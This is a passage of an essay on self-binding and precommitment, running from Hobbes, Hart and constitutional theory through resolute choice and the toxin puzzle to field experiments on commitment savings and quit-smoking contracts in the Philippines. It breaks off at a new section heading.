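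Kanygina's own example has the same limitation. Linda, a diabetic, tells herself that a piece or two of cake can't hurt, eats some and feels guilty. Kanygina thinks the guilt is appropriate, so Linda's duty must have survived her decision, but the duty did not stop her from eating the cake.

### Vows and ropes

A vow is a normative bond, which changes what an agent ought to do, while a rope is a causal bond, which changes what the agent can do. Hobbes's argument is about normative bonds. The authority to make a rule usually includes the authority to cancel it, but an agent that can do something physical often cannot undo it.

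Seneca tells a story about Julius Caesar that illustrates the difference. After winning the civil war, Caesar came across letters to his enemy Pompey from men who seemed to have opposed him or stayed neutral. He burned them, because he preferred not to risk becoming angry. If he had instead vowed not to punish these men, he could have released himself from the vow and nobody in Rome could have stopped him, but he had no way to restore the burned letters.

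A causal bond therefore works only if the agent cannot undo it. A king who can dismiss the guards he posted to restrain himself is not bound by them, however strong they are.

An agent with full power over itself faces a dilemma when it tries to bind itself. Suppose it can undo any restriction on itself instantly, with no effort or penalty. It adopts a restriction and later wants to do what the restriction forbids. If it can still remove the restriction, it must rely on its own resolve not to. If it cannot, it no longer has full power over itself.

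An agent that can lift any ban it places on itself can't bind itself by adding more bans. If it forbids itself to lift the first ban, it can lift the second ban and then the first. To bind itself, it needs at least one ban that it cannot lift.

An agent can therefore bind itself only by giving up some of its power, as Caesar did. Letting someone else control the release, as Ulysses did, also gives up power, because an agent that can overrule or replace that person is no more bound than the king with his guards.

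The loss only has to last as long as the temptation, though. If a craving passes in an hour and getting free takes a day, the agent is bound for as long as it needs to be, even though it can eventually undo the restriction. So the strict form of the dilemma applies only to an agent that can undo its restrictions before a temptation passes.

### Why a vow has no legal force

Ordinary people lack a sovereign's power over the law, but they have much the same power over their own vows, because courts enforce promises to other people but not promises to oneself. Schelling called this "a stunning principle of social organization and legal philosophy". He noted that a vow can be described either as no contract at all or as a contract from which the person can release himself whenever he likes, with the same result.

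Schelling gave several American examples in his 1982 lectures. Someone who checks into a weight-loss camp cannot authorise the managers to keep him there once he asks to leave. He can agree to pay them only if they succeed in keeping him, but he cannot sue them for letting him go. A person also cannot write a will that he is unable to change. Dr Jekyll can ask to be locked up, but his keepers have to let Mr Hyde out when he asks.

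Schelling found this strange because the law recognises that being able to bind oneself is part of being free. For example, someone who can make an enforceable promise can get a loan, because the lender can rely on repayment. But the law does not enforce a promise that would benefit only the person who makes it.

One way around this is to find someone else who has an interest in the promise. A recruit who joins the army to learn discipline cannot just change his mind, because the army has a legal claim to his service and wants to keep him. A promise to a friend is much weaker, because the friend can cancel it. Kading considered a friend who has also promised never to cancel it. But if both want to be free of the arrangement, the person who made the original promise can release the friend from the second promise, and the friend can then release him from the first. This is why the Russian nobleman's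 plan depends on whether his wife would still be bound by her promise after he told her to forget it.

Schelling suggested that the law might let people make contracts in which they give up the power to release the other party. Under such a contract, a skydiving instructor could have the right and the duty to push a frightened student out of the plane, or a clinic could lock up a smoker until he had gone thirty days without a cigarette. If the smoker screamed to be let out, an inspector would check that he was screaming only for cigarettes.

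Such contracts would need someone willing to enforce them. Schelling asked who would bother to make sure he did the twenty push-ups he had vowed to do before breakfast. The state could reward informers, but he objected that this would treat a broken vow like a crime. He concluded that cautious experiments might be worthwhile, and that a reasonable legal philosophy could take generations to develop.

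### Kings who order their own judges to disobey

Baruch Spinoza thought that even a king could bind himself through other people. In a passage that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*, Spinoza writes that kings usually tell their judges to apply the law even if the king orders otherwise. He regards a state's fundamental laws as the king's permanent decrees. A minister who refuses an order that conflicts with them is therefore obeying the king, just as Ulysses' crew obeyed him by refusing to untie him.

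This explains how judges can be loyal to a king while disobeying him. It justifies their refusal when the king gives an unlawful order in anger, but not when he calmly announces that he is revoking his earlier instruction. Spinoza's reasoning implies that the judges should refuse only while that instruction stands, so to bind himself the king must also be unable to revoke it.

Spinoza does mention such kings. He says the Persians worshipped their kings as gods, but the kings could not repeal a law once it was established. His source is chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel. King Darius's officials want to trap Daniel, whom the king values, so they persuade Darius to sign a decree that for thirty days anyone who prays to any god or man except the king will be thrown to the lions. Darius spends the rest of the day trying to save Daniel, but the officials remind him that no royal decree can be changed,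 and he gives in. Daniel survives only by a miracle. The rule kept Darius from correcting a moment of weakness instead of protecting him from one.

### Parliaments that cannot limit themselves

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of an all-powerful god to distinguish two meanings of "full power". If the god has unlimited power at every moment of its existence, it can never reduce its own power. If its power includes the ability to give up its omnipotence for good, it can limit itself, but it is no longer omnipotent once it does.

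Hart applied the same distinction to parliaments. A parliament with continuing sovereignty can repeal any earlier law, even one meant to be permanent, so it cannot bind its successors. A parliament with self-embracing sovereignty can put some laws permanently beyond repeal, which leaves later parliaments with less power than it had. Hart thought that both arrangements were possible, and that a country had whichever one its courts and officials accepted. In Britain, they accepted continuing sovereignty.

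So Hobbes's argument holds for a sovereign whose power is continuing, but he was wrong to assume that every sovereign's power must be. Whether an individual agent's power is continuing or self-embracing is also a question of fact. Caesar's power over the letters was self-embracing, because he could destroy them and could not get them back.

A parliament's case is different because its powers exist only while people recognise them. If judges and officials came to believe that no parliament can bind its successors, a "permanent" law could be repealed even though its wording had not changed. A written limit on power works only if someone is prepared to enforce it. James Madison made a related point in 1788 when he warned against trusting to "parchment barriers".

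A parliament can also pass a law requiring voters to approve some later change in a referendum. Hart described this as redefining the legislature rather than binding it, though he admitted that the two are hard to distinguish. In terms of the dilemma, parliament has given the voters part of the power to release it from its commitment.

### Do constitutions bind their makers?

A constitution hardly binds the people who write it if they can easily change it. If it is hard to change and lasts for centuries, most of the people it binds had no part in writing it. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional precommitment, calls these the non-bindingness problem and the binding-others problem. It replies that people can have commitments that they did not choose. That may be true, but people with such commitments have not bound themselves.

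Elster came to doubt that constitution-making is mainly self-binding, partly because his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had objected that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. For example, a party that expects to lose the next election has an obvious reason to put its favourite policies beyond the reach of a simple majority. It might say it is protecting the nation from its own future weakness, even though the majority it fears may be making its decisions calmly.

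Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, begins with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. According to Kis, in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes replies that a group cannot decide anything together until its members have agreed on how to decide. A committee that reconsidered how to count votes after every vote would never settle anything else. By making its procedures hard to change, one generation enables later ones to act as a group.

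This also weakens Hobbes's argument when the sovereign is an assembly. An assembly can repeal its voting rules only by a vote, which itself requires rules. It can replace any particular rule, but it cannot drop all of them without becoming a crowd. A single person can change his mind without a procedure, so Holmes's argument gives him no similar reason to bind himself.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that choosing a procedure is not precommitment. Ulysses rules out a particular act, going to the Sirens' island, whereas a voting rule leaves a community free to adopt any policy that wins the vote. He seems right about voting rules, but many constitutions also forbid particular laws, and Holmes's point about procedures does much less to justify those prohibitions.

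Kis reports two further objections from Waldron to comparing a constitution with Ulysses' rope. First, Ulysses is sane when he gives the order and enchanted when he wants to cancel it, but a constitution's framers and a later legislature may simply disagree in good faith, and nothing makes the earlier majority's opinion the community's real one. Communities do sometimes panic, but Waldron thinks a delay before a law takes effect could deal with that. Second, Ulysses gives his crew exact instructions, whereas judges must use their own judgement to interpret abstract principles.

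Kis accepts both differences but denies that they settle the matter. Even people who are never irrational can have reason to commit themselves to a procedure more likely to produce good decisions. In a large electorate, a single vote almost never changes the result, so voters have little reason to study each issue. Elected representatives have more time, more help and a realistic chance of affecting the outcome. A community may therefore benefit from letting them make its laws, even though it then can't tell them how to vote. Kis adds that representatives also disagree with voters and use their own judgement, so Waldron's objections would count against elected legislatures, which Waldron supports.

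This is a good reply to Waldron, but it gives the binding a different purpose. Ulysses wants protection from a desire he already knows is foolish, whereas Kis's voters hand decisions to people better placed to make them, as a patient might leave the details of an operation to a surgeon.

Waldron also argues that adopting a restriction democratically does not make the restriction democratic. As González-Ricoy (2013) explains the argument in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, an undemocratic policy would still be undemocratic if a people voted for it. González-Ricoy defends precommitment theories against this criticism, but Mill's example of a man who sells himself into slavery is similar, because the man's free choice does not make him free afterwards.

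The objection about judgement applies to individuals too. Ulysses could leave his crew no discretion because he knew what he would hear and when the danger would be over. An agent that cannot foresee so much has a harder choice when it gives someone else the power to release it. It can give that person fixed instructions, which may turn out wrong for the situation, or it can let them decide, in which case their judgement replaces its own.

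## Binding oneself or relying on a resolution

An agent that always kept its resolutions would not need ropes, guards or locked accounts. Removing options would waste resources and leave it unable to use those options if it later learned of a good reason to. Whether people can keep their resolutions this reliably is a question for psychology. Philosophers also doubt whether they should, because keeping a resolution can mean doing something one no longer prefers to do, and it isn't obvious that this is ever rational.

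### What resolve is worth

The agent from the earlier example divides each reward by one plus the days of delay. On Tuesday it will choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. Suppose that on Monday it can pay 3, deducted from Wednesday's payment, to remove the option of taking 16.

```
Monday
 ├── Pay to remove the 16 ........... 27 on Wednesday
 └── Keep both options
       └── Tuesday
             ├── Take the 16 ........ 16 on Tuesday
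             └── Wait ............... 30 on Wednesday
```

| Agent | What it does | Worth on Monday | Worth on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps both options, then takes the 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Sophisticated | Pays to remove the 16 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Resolute | Keeps both options, then waits | 10 | 15 |

The sophisticated and resolute agents both end up waiting, but only the resolute agent saves the fee.

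Edward McClennen thinks resolute choice is rational in cases like this. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he wants a plan the agent can defend both when it makes the plan and when it has to act. The resolute agent's plan is better than the sophisticated agent's on both days. Binding uses up something the earlier and later selves both value, so both gain if the earlier self can rely on the later one.

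But by Tuesday no one can charge the resolute agent the fee, so its choice is between 15 and 16 rather than between 15 and 13.5. Why should it follow a plan that its present preferences reject?

McClennen describes the earlier and later selves as striking a fair bargain. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the earlier self is gone by the time the later one acts, so it cannot respond if the later self breaks the bargain.

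The later self does have a reason to cooperate if the same choice will keep coming up. Suppose the agent faces it every week and expects that taking the 16 once will make it stop trusting itself and pay the fee every week from then on. Giving in gains it 1 on Tuesday. The agent discounts next week's fee of 3 to a third of a unit and the following week's to less than a fifth, but the next eight fees together are worth slightly more than 1. An agent that expects at least eight more such choices should therefore wait, even by its preferences on Tuesday.

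This argument works only if the agent believes that one lapse would ruin its trust in itself, and that holding out now means it will hold out later. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton points out that people can reasonably doubt both. Many smokers quit only after several attempts, and refusing the first cigarette is easier than continuing to refuse. The argument also gives an agent no reason to wait if it will face the choice only once.

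The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) summarises a more general answer from David Gauthier and McClennen, who hold that a rational agent deliberates in whichever way best serves its concerns. An agent that always picks the act that looks best at the time ends up with 8, or with 9 if it gives something up to bind itself. An agent that sticks to plans it did well to adopt gets 10. On this view, it is therefore rational to stick to such a plan even when another act would serve the agent better.

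### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests this answer. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have that intention at midnight, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you may keep it whether or not you drink. You may not arrange outside incentives or hire a hypnotist to implant the intention.

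Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but the billionaire pays for intending at midnight to drink it, whether or not you do. By the afternoon, drinking will only make you ill for a day. You know this at midnight, so you will expect not to drink, and it seems impossible to intend something you are confident you won't do.

Kavka's puzzle is a harder test than the choice between 16 and 30. Waiting on Tuesday at least brings the agent a larger reward, whereas in Kavka's case the benefit comes entirely from forming the intention, not from acting on it.

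Gauthier and McClennen accept that you should drink. They say that if you did well to adopt the plan, reason requires you to carry it out, and that agents who reason this way can get the million. Many people would rather reject the theory than accept this conclusion.

Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, uses a milder case from the philosopher Howard Sobel. Someone offers you a nickel for intending to hand over a pencil, and you keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. It seems a rational agent could form this intention. Mintoff adds that a rational agent does not intend to do irrational things, so once you have the intention, handing over the pencil must have become rational.

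The same premise also supports the opposite conclusion. If handing over the pencil is still pointless, a rational agent who sees this cannot intend to do it, and so does not get the nickel. The case may seem easier than Kavka's only because people hand over pencils without much thought.

Derek Parfit's account of "rational irrationality" suggests where Gauthier's argument goes wrong. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He reels about, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive.

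It was rational for the man to take the drug but irrational for him to ask the robber to kill his children, even though the drug worked only because he would say such things. So a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational. Gauthier's argument shows that a person would benefit from being someone who drinks the toxin, but not that drinking it is rational.

If Parfit is right, making oneself resolute can be a kind of self-binding, similar to the hypnosis on Elster's list. The agent changes itself so that it will later act against its reasons. Seeing that this change would be useful is not enough to bring it about.

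Bratman treats temptation and the toxin puzzle differently. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party. You know that at the party you will think it better to drink more, and that you would later regret it. If you keep the resolution, you will be glad the next day, whereas if you drink the toxin, you will wish you hadn't. Bratman therefore thinks that sticking to the plan can be part of governing oneself over time in the wine case but not in the toxin case.

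This verdict seems right in both cases, although later approval can mislead, as Orpheus' contentment with his fixed values does. The verdict also means that the toxin puzzle is an objection only to the broader principle that a plan worth adopting is always worth carrying out, not to ordinary resolutions against temptation.

### Whether a decision can be a reason

Bratman's answer to the main objection begins with the purpose of plans. People have little time to think and many things to coordinate, so they settle some questions early and build later decisions around them. Someone who has decided to attend a conference can work out how to get there and rule out a meeting at home on the same day. Planning works only if people do not reconsider every plan whenever they feel like it.

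The philosopher John Broome gives an example of what can go wrong when an agent doesn't stick to a decision. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are so different in value that neither is better, nor are they equal. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and just as reasonably turn back at its foot. But this is worse than never having set out, because he has badly damaged his son's trust. He could have avoided this by deciding either to obey or to save Isaac and sticking to that decision, without anyone having to bind him.

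Temptation is harder, because at the party you really do think it better to drink more. Bratman suggests that people also care about governing their own lives over time, and that this concern can tip the balance back towards the resolution, though other concerns may outweigh it. He also distinguishes governing oneself from merely managing oneself. Ulysses manages himself well, but the rope tying him to the mast prevents him from governing himself.

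Verbeek argues that a decision can itself justify the later act. In his example, Ulysses expects to prefer the bar when he passes it, but he knows that he will be deciding in a hurry and may misjudge what the evening is worth. This gives him a reason to decide in advance and, once he has decided, to ignore his later preference, because he has grounds to doubt the judgement behind it. New information might justify reconsidering, but the preference is not new information, since he expected it.

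Verbeek rejects Scott Shapiro's simpler account, on which a genuine decision makes the other option unavailable. If that were true, deciding to do the right thing would completely cure weakness of will. It would also be impossible to criticise someone for going into the bar after deciding not to, because going in would prove that he had never really decided.

Critics object that bootstrapping, or creating a reason to do something just by deciding to do it, is impossible. Broome thinks that a decision creates no reason, and that someone who has made one is only required either to carry it out or to give it up. Verbeek replies with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to give it to Jane if a coin lands tails and to Peter if it lands heads. It lands tails, so fairness now requires her to give it to Jane. If she had made the opposite plan,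 the same toss would have required her to give it to Peter.

The example shows that some decisions create reasons, but the reason here is that breaking the terms of a lottery between two people would be unfair. A man alone outside a bar is not unfair to anyone if he changes his mind. Govert den Hartogh's account, which Verbeek discusses, fits this man better. Den Hartogh compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders, which a patient follows because the doctor is better placed to judge. The orders lose their authority if the patient learns something the doctor did not know, or has no reason to think his own judgment would be worse. Verbeek tends to agree about Ulysses, though not about every decision.

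On this account, a resolution has an advantage over a rope because it gives way when the later self knows better. But the account helps the agent choosing between 16 and 30 only if its preference on Tuesday is a mistake. If the agent simply cares more about rewards that are close, and has calculated correctly, its Monday self is no better placed to judge than its Tuesday self.

### Refusing to reopen the question

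Holton answers the objection differently, by distinguishing between reconsidering a resolution and revising it. On his account, willpower is mainly the ability to refuse to reconsider. Someone who has resolved to stop smoking can remind themselves of the resolution and the reasons for it without reopening the question of whether to smoke. If they do reopen it in front of a cigarette, they will probably smoke. Holton compares reopening the question to removing the bolts from a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water.

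He draws on Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came back and get two. Children were much worse at waiting when they could see the cookies, whether they were looking at the one cookie or the two. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one managed to fall asleep.

These children needed little willpower once they had distracted themselves. IAI's online article *New Year's resolutions and the myth of self-control* similarly reports research suggesting that the most self-controlled people arrange their surroundings so that temptations don't arise. If so, some of what looks like resolve is a mild form of binding.

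Holton also cited experiments in which people who had just resisted one temptation gave up sooner on the next task, as if willpower tired like a muscle. He warned that this evidence was recent and open to other interpretations. Later attempts to repeat such experiments across many laboratories found little or no effect.

The distinction between reconsidering and revising also bears on whether keeping a resolution is rational. Holton imagines a young smoker who should give up soon but would come to no harm from this morning's cigarette. She may as well smoke it if she has resolved to stop next week, but she should not if she has resolved to stop today. Holton claims that the resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider, and that people who follow such reasons generally do better in the long run. He does not claim that the resolution would outweigh her reasons to smoke if she did reconsider.

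His lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009), set out two principles that separate this view from the main objection. The weaker principle rules out forming intentions that agents expect they should reconsider and revise. The stronger one rules out forming intentions that they should revise if they reconsidered them. The agent waiting for the 30 breaks the stronger principle, because a fresh comparison on Tuesday would favour the 16, but it need not break the weaker one if it has good reason not to make that comparison.

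Holton thinks habits of this kind won't solve the toxin puzzle, because such offers are too rare for anyone to form a habit around them. Someone who stops to decide whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. But if the necessities of life went only to people who intended to endure pointless suffering, he thinks we would bring up our children never to reopen such intentions, and that this would be perfectly rational.

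It is less clear that refusing to reconsider can protect an agent from strong temptation. In his later account, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to act and one not to let temptation deflect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Ferrero raises the related worry that undoing a decision takes no more than making it did. This is Hobbes's problem again, although undoing a decision may require thinking about it, which a distracted or strong-willed person can avoid.

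### Professor Procrastinate

An agent that doubts its own resolve has to decide whether to plan around its likely failure. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to do it. If he accepted, however, he would keep putting it off and never write the review, even though nothing would prevent him from writing it. If he declines, the editor will find someone less expert.

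Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by the other person is worth 6, and having no review is worth 0. Actualists hold that he should decide based on what he would actually do if he accepted, so he should decline. Possibilists hold that he should decide based on the best he could do, so he should accept and write the review.

Both views have awkward consequences. Jackson and Pargetter agree that Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, because that is the best thing he could do, but they also say he ought not to accept. On their view, his laziness frees him from a task that a more conscientious person would have to take on. Under possibilism, the same standard applies to him as to everyone else, but if he accepts as required and then doesn't write the review, nobody will review the book.

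The two views also differ on self-binding. Under actualism, an agent that could wait for the 30 but would not should pay the fee on Monday, because 9 is better than the 8 it would otherwise get. Under possibilism, it should keep both options and wait, since it could do this and get 10. A possibilist can still recommend binding to someone who would be literally unable to resist, and can also say that people who are going to fail in their duty should at least limit the damage. But a weak-willed agent needs the second piece of advice on Monday, and to use it the agent has to predict its own failure.

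### Is it evasive to predict one's own failure?

Some philosophers think that predicting one's own weakness of will is a way of avoiding responsibility. David Enoch points out that if you tell someone to save a drowning child and they answer "but I'm not gonna", they have not given you any reason why they shouldn't. Berislav Marušić uses the term "epistemic evasion" for predicting what one will do when one ought to decide.

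White (2020), in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, defends some predictions of this kind. He imagines you are thinking of calling your mother on Mother's Day. You could be kind to her, but past calls suggest that you will say something cruel. An email would disappoint her less than a cruel call. White thinks it is permissible to send the email instead. When you predict that you will be cruel, you admit that you can't settle now how you will behave on the phone, because you may abandon any resolution you make. You don't deny that the choice will be yours, or that you would be to blame for being cruel.

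White accepts that a prediction about the choice one is making now is no help in making it. Someone wondering whether to get out of bed cannot treat "I'll probably stay here" as a reason either way, because they can prove it wrong by getting up. This does not apply to predictions about later choices, which self-binding depends on.

However, White doesn't think people should treat their own failings just like the weather. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. A man who doubts he will keep to his diet orders the extra-cheese pizza. If they judge only by expected value, both may be right that holding out briefly would achieve nothing. White objects that they use a predicted failure to justify pursuing benefits they ought to give up.

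He therefore proposes what he calls an anti-opportunism constraint. A predicted failure can help justify a second-best choice only if the reasons for that choice don't conflict with doing what would be best. Sparing your mother's feelings is a reason both for the email and for a kind call. Popularity is a reason for Pierre to betray his friend now, but it counts against what he ought to do, which is to keep the secret.

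Self-binding usually passes this test. The agent that pays to remove the 16 wants the larger reward, which it would also get by waiting unaided. Procrastinate passes if he declines so that the book gets reviewed, but not if he just wants a free afternoon. White's constraint avoids the worst consequence of actualism without requiring people to ignore what they know about themselves.

White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to stop smoking but keeps a nearly full packet because a new one would cost her $10 if she relapsed. Keeping it makes a relapse more likely, but she isn't taking advantage of her weakness, since saving money is compatible with giving up. White suspects that an agent should give less weight to the downsides of failure when considering a step that would help it succeed. An agent that keeps an override because new locks would be expensive if it gave in is reasoning like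 Patty. The chance of learning something important is a better reason to keep it.

### When a resolution is enough

White says that an agent should consider both how likely they are to follow through and how bad a failed attempt would be. He imagines Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green will probably walk in, lose his nerve and leave without confessing. He should still go in, because a failed attempt does little harm and a confession matters a great deal. The call to your mother is different because the main thing to avoid there is a failed attempt.

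The same comparison applies to the choice between paying the fee and relying on a resolution. Paying is worth 9 on Monday. A resolution is worth 10 if the agent keeps it and 8 if it doesn't, so the agent should rely on the resolution if it is more than 50% likely to keep it. But if a lapse would mean a loss of 1,000, that probability must be above 99.9%.

Resolutions are most useful against temptations that do harm only when we give in repeatedly. Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" wears a device with 1,001 settings, each giving a slightly stronger electric current. Once a week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth taking, yet taking them all will leave him in agony. Bratman would have him choose a stopping point and keep to it. If he goes one setting too far, he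 does himself no noticeable harm, and he can still stop the next week.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the agent needs a plan at all. Someone who surfs the web instead of writing an important memo has to stop in good time, but not at any particular second. Chrisoula Andreou takes a position between theirs and Bratman's. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), she argues that some benefits of self-control may be unattainable without restraint. But in *Choosing Well* (2023), she holds that rationality requires people to avoid defeating their own purposes, and that they need to favour earlier intentions only when doing otherwise would be self-defeating.

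Andreou's view would let the self-torturer ignore his planned stopping point if he was sure to stop soon afterwards, but it needs a way to identify the outcomes he must avoid. His preferences cannot settle this because they are circular. He prefers each setting to the one below it, but prefers the lowest to the highest. Andreou instead relies on whether people judge outcomes acceptable or unacceptable. Philosophers sympathetic to standard choice theory continue to question this answer.

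None of these accounts makes it safe to rely on a resolution when a single lapse would be ruinous. Tenenbaum and Raffman's web surfer can lapse occasionally, but an agent that could ruin itself on any day has to show restraint every time. Even if McClennen is right that resolute choice is rational, an agent may mistakenly think it is resolute. It would then keep both options, give in, and end up no better off than the naive agent.

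An agent can correct this mistake about small temptations through experience, because breaking many minor resolutions teaches it how far to trust itself. It cannot safely learn this about a temptation that would ruin it the first time it gave in. Ulysses had never heard the Sirens, so he did not know whether he could resist them, and testing himself could have killed him.

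## What experiments with voluntary restrictions have found

Economists have studied voluntary restrictions by offering people a way to limit their own future choices about saving, smoking or exercise, then recording who accepts and what happens next. The better experiments make the offer to people chosen at random and compare everyone who received it, including those who refused, with everyone who was not offered it. Comparing those who accept with those who refuse would be misleading, because people who sign a contract to stop smoking probably want to stop more than others do.

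### Savings under lock and key

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank offered some of its clients an account that paid the same interest as an ordinary one but did not allow withdrawals until a date or balance they chose. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28%) accepted.

After a year, savings in the group assigned to the offer of a locked account had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a group the bank left alone. The difference equals 81% of what clients held at the start, but the estimate is imprecise. The bank had also sent marketers to the homes of clients in the offer group to talk about saving, which might have worked without the lock. A third group received only the visit. Savings grew by 288 pesos more with the offer than with the visit alone, a difference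 that could easily be chance. The share of clients who increased their savings is a steadier measure because a few rich clients cannot distort it. The offer raised that share by 10 percentage points compared with no contact and by about 6 compared with the visit alone, and neither difference looks like chance.

Half of the accounts never received another deposit after the opening 100 pesos. Of the 62 clients who locked their money until they reached a target balance, six reached it within the year. The account blocked withdrawals, but many clients evidently had more trouble making deposits.

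The researchers also tested whether clients with time-inconsistent preferences were more likely to accept. They asked people to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between 200 in six months and 300 in seven. About 27% were more impatient about the near choice than the distant one, like the agent choosing between 16 and 30. Women who answered this way were 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though the evidence is only moderately strong, and among men the difference was small and uncertain. Another 20% were more impatient about the distant choice, which suggests that some of the answers were noise. Some clients may also have wanted to keep their money from relatives rather than from themselves.

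### Betting on giving up smoking

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher restriction on the same island. Bank staff approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a contract to quit smoking. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months, usually through a collector who visited every week, and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money without interest if they passed and gave all of it to charity if they failed.

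Only 83 people (11%) signed. On average they put in about 550 pesos, a fifth of a month's income. After six months, 29 passed the test and 54 lost their deposits.

The main result comes from a surprise test at twelve months, when participants no longer had money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who had not. The range reflects different assumptions about the roughly 40% of people who never took the test. Since only 9% to 15% of the comparison group passed, this is a large improvement.

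The signed contracts cannot explain the whole effect. A gain of 3.4 points among 781 smokers means about 27 extra people stopped, but only 21 signers passed at twelve months, and some of those would have stopped anyway. Giné and colleagues suggest that the offer may have encouraged a few people who turned it down to stop. The estimate may also be too high, because its margin of error is about as large as the effect. The paper discloses that Karlan was president of a company that offers such contracts online and that Zinman was one of its advisers.

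The signers were partly aware of their weakness. They were more likely than those who refused to say that they avoided places that made them want to smoke (66% against 51%). They were also more hopeful, with 74% saying they would stop within six months, compared with 48% of those who refused. Barely half as many signers stopped as had said they would. Those who failed lost 277 pesos on average, while those who passed had staked nearly four times as much. A larger deposit may have strengthened their resolve, or the people most likely to succeed may have been willing to risk more. The smokers chose their own deposits, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Some who failed said they had smoked less, so they may still have benefited.

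One woman who passed worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes. She told an interviewer that fear of losing her savings had helped her refuse. She started smoking again after about a year and soon reached 20 cigarettes a day.

### When the fine is too small

A restriction that is too weak can be worse than none. The agent in the earlier example broke its restriction anyway and also paid the fine of one half. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) found that many people end up in the same position.

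John's experiment, published in its final form in 2020, involved 913 people in low-income areas of Mindanao. Each planned to save for a large expense, such as school fees, and received a free ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. John then offered a random half a contract to make regular deposits or pay charity a fine they had set themselves. She offered a quarter the option of locking their savings until they reached a goal, as in the earlier Philippine experiment, and made the rest no further offer.

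| | Regular deposits with a fine | Savings locked until a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 27% | 42% |
| Extra savings per person offered, after about 130 days | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Broke the contract, or never deposited again | 55% | 79% |

The contract with a fine raised average savings far more because it required people to make deposits. Yet most of those who signed it broke it and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters stopped immediately after opening the account, and most of the other clients completed their plans. If illness or lost work had caused the defaults, more people would have stopped partway through, so John suspects that many had chosen fines too small to keep them saving.

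Her model explains how this can happen to people who know they have a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman earns 1,000 pesos this month and 1,000 next month. She wants something that costs 1,800 and is worth 1,850 to her, so she must save 800 this month. Each month there is a 10% chance that she loses her income. If that happens this month, she cannot save and has to pay the fine. When the time comes to save, she multiplies the value of everything next month by β. The smallest fine that will make her save is

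800 − β × (0.1 × 800 + 0.9 × 850) = 800 − 845β.

The plan succeeds 81% of the time and gains her 50 when it does, so it is worth 40.5 on average. She must weigh that against a 10% chance of paying the fine through bad luck.

| β | Smallest fine that works | Average gain from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 209 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 293 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 462 | −6 |

A woman whose β is 0.6, and who knows it, sets a fine of 293 and gains 11 on average. If she slightly overestimates her β, at 0.7, she sets a fine of only 209, spends the money anyway and loses the 209. A woman who knows that her β is 0.4 will not agree to a fine, because one big enough to stop her spending would be too dangerous if she lost her income.

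So the people who sign will include many who are slightly too confident, and some of those who know themselves best will refuse. John's data fit this pattern. She estimated how well people understood their own weakness by combining a test of time-inconsistency with a question about temptation. For a given level of inconsistency, people who understood it better were less likely to sign, but those who did sign set higher fines and defaulted less. Her measure of self-knowledge is indirect, though, and she considers other explanations, such as pressure from the bank's marketers.

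Defaults are common elsewhere too. John collected figures from other experiments, including these:

| Restriction | Accepted | Kept to it, among those who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit lost after failing a smoking test | 11% | 34% |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | 14% | 34% made at least one |
| Money lost after 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% |
| Payment only when sober | 49% | 63% |
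| Half a day's pay lost for missing a work target | 36% | 97% |

The data-entry workers in the last row chose their own targets and set them cautiously, but they did not choose the penalty, which was large. Their success supports John's view that weak penalties are a large part of the problem. It also suggests that people may be better at judging how much they can do than how large a penalty they need to make them do it.

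### Strict and lenient restrictions

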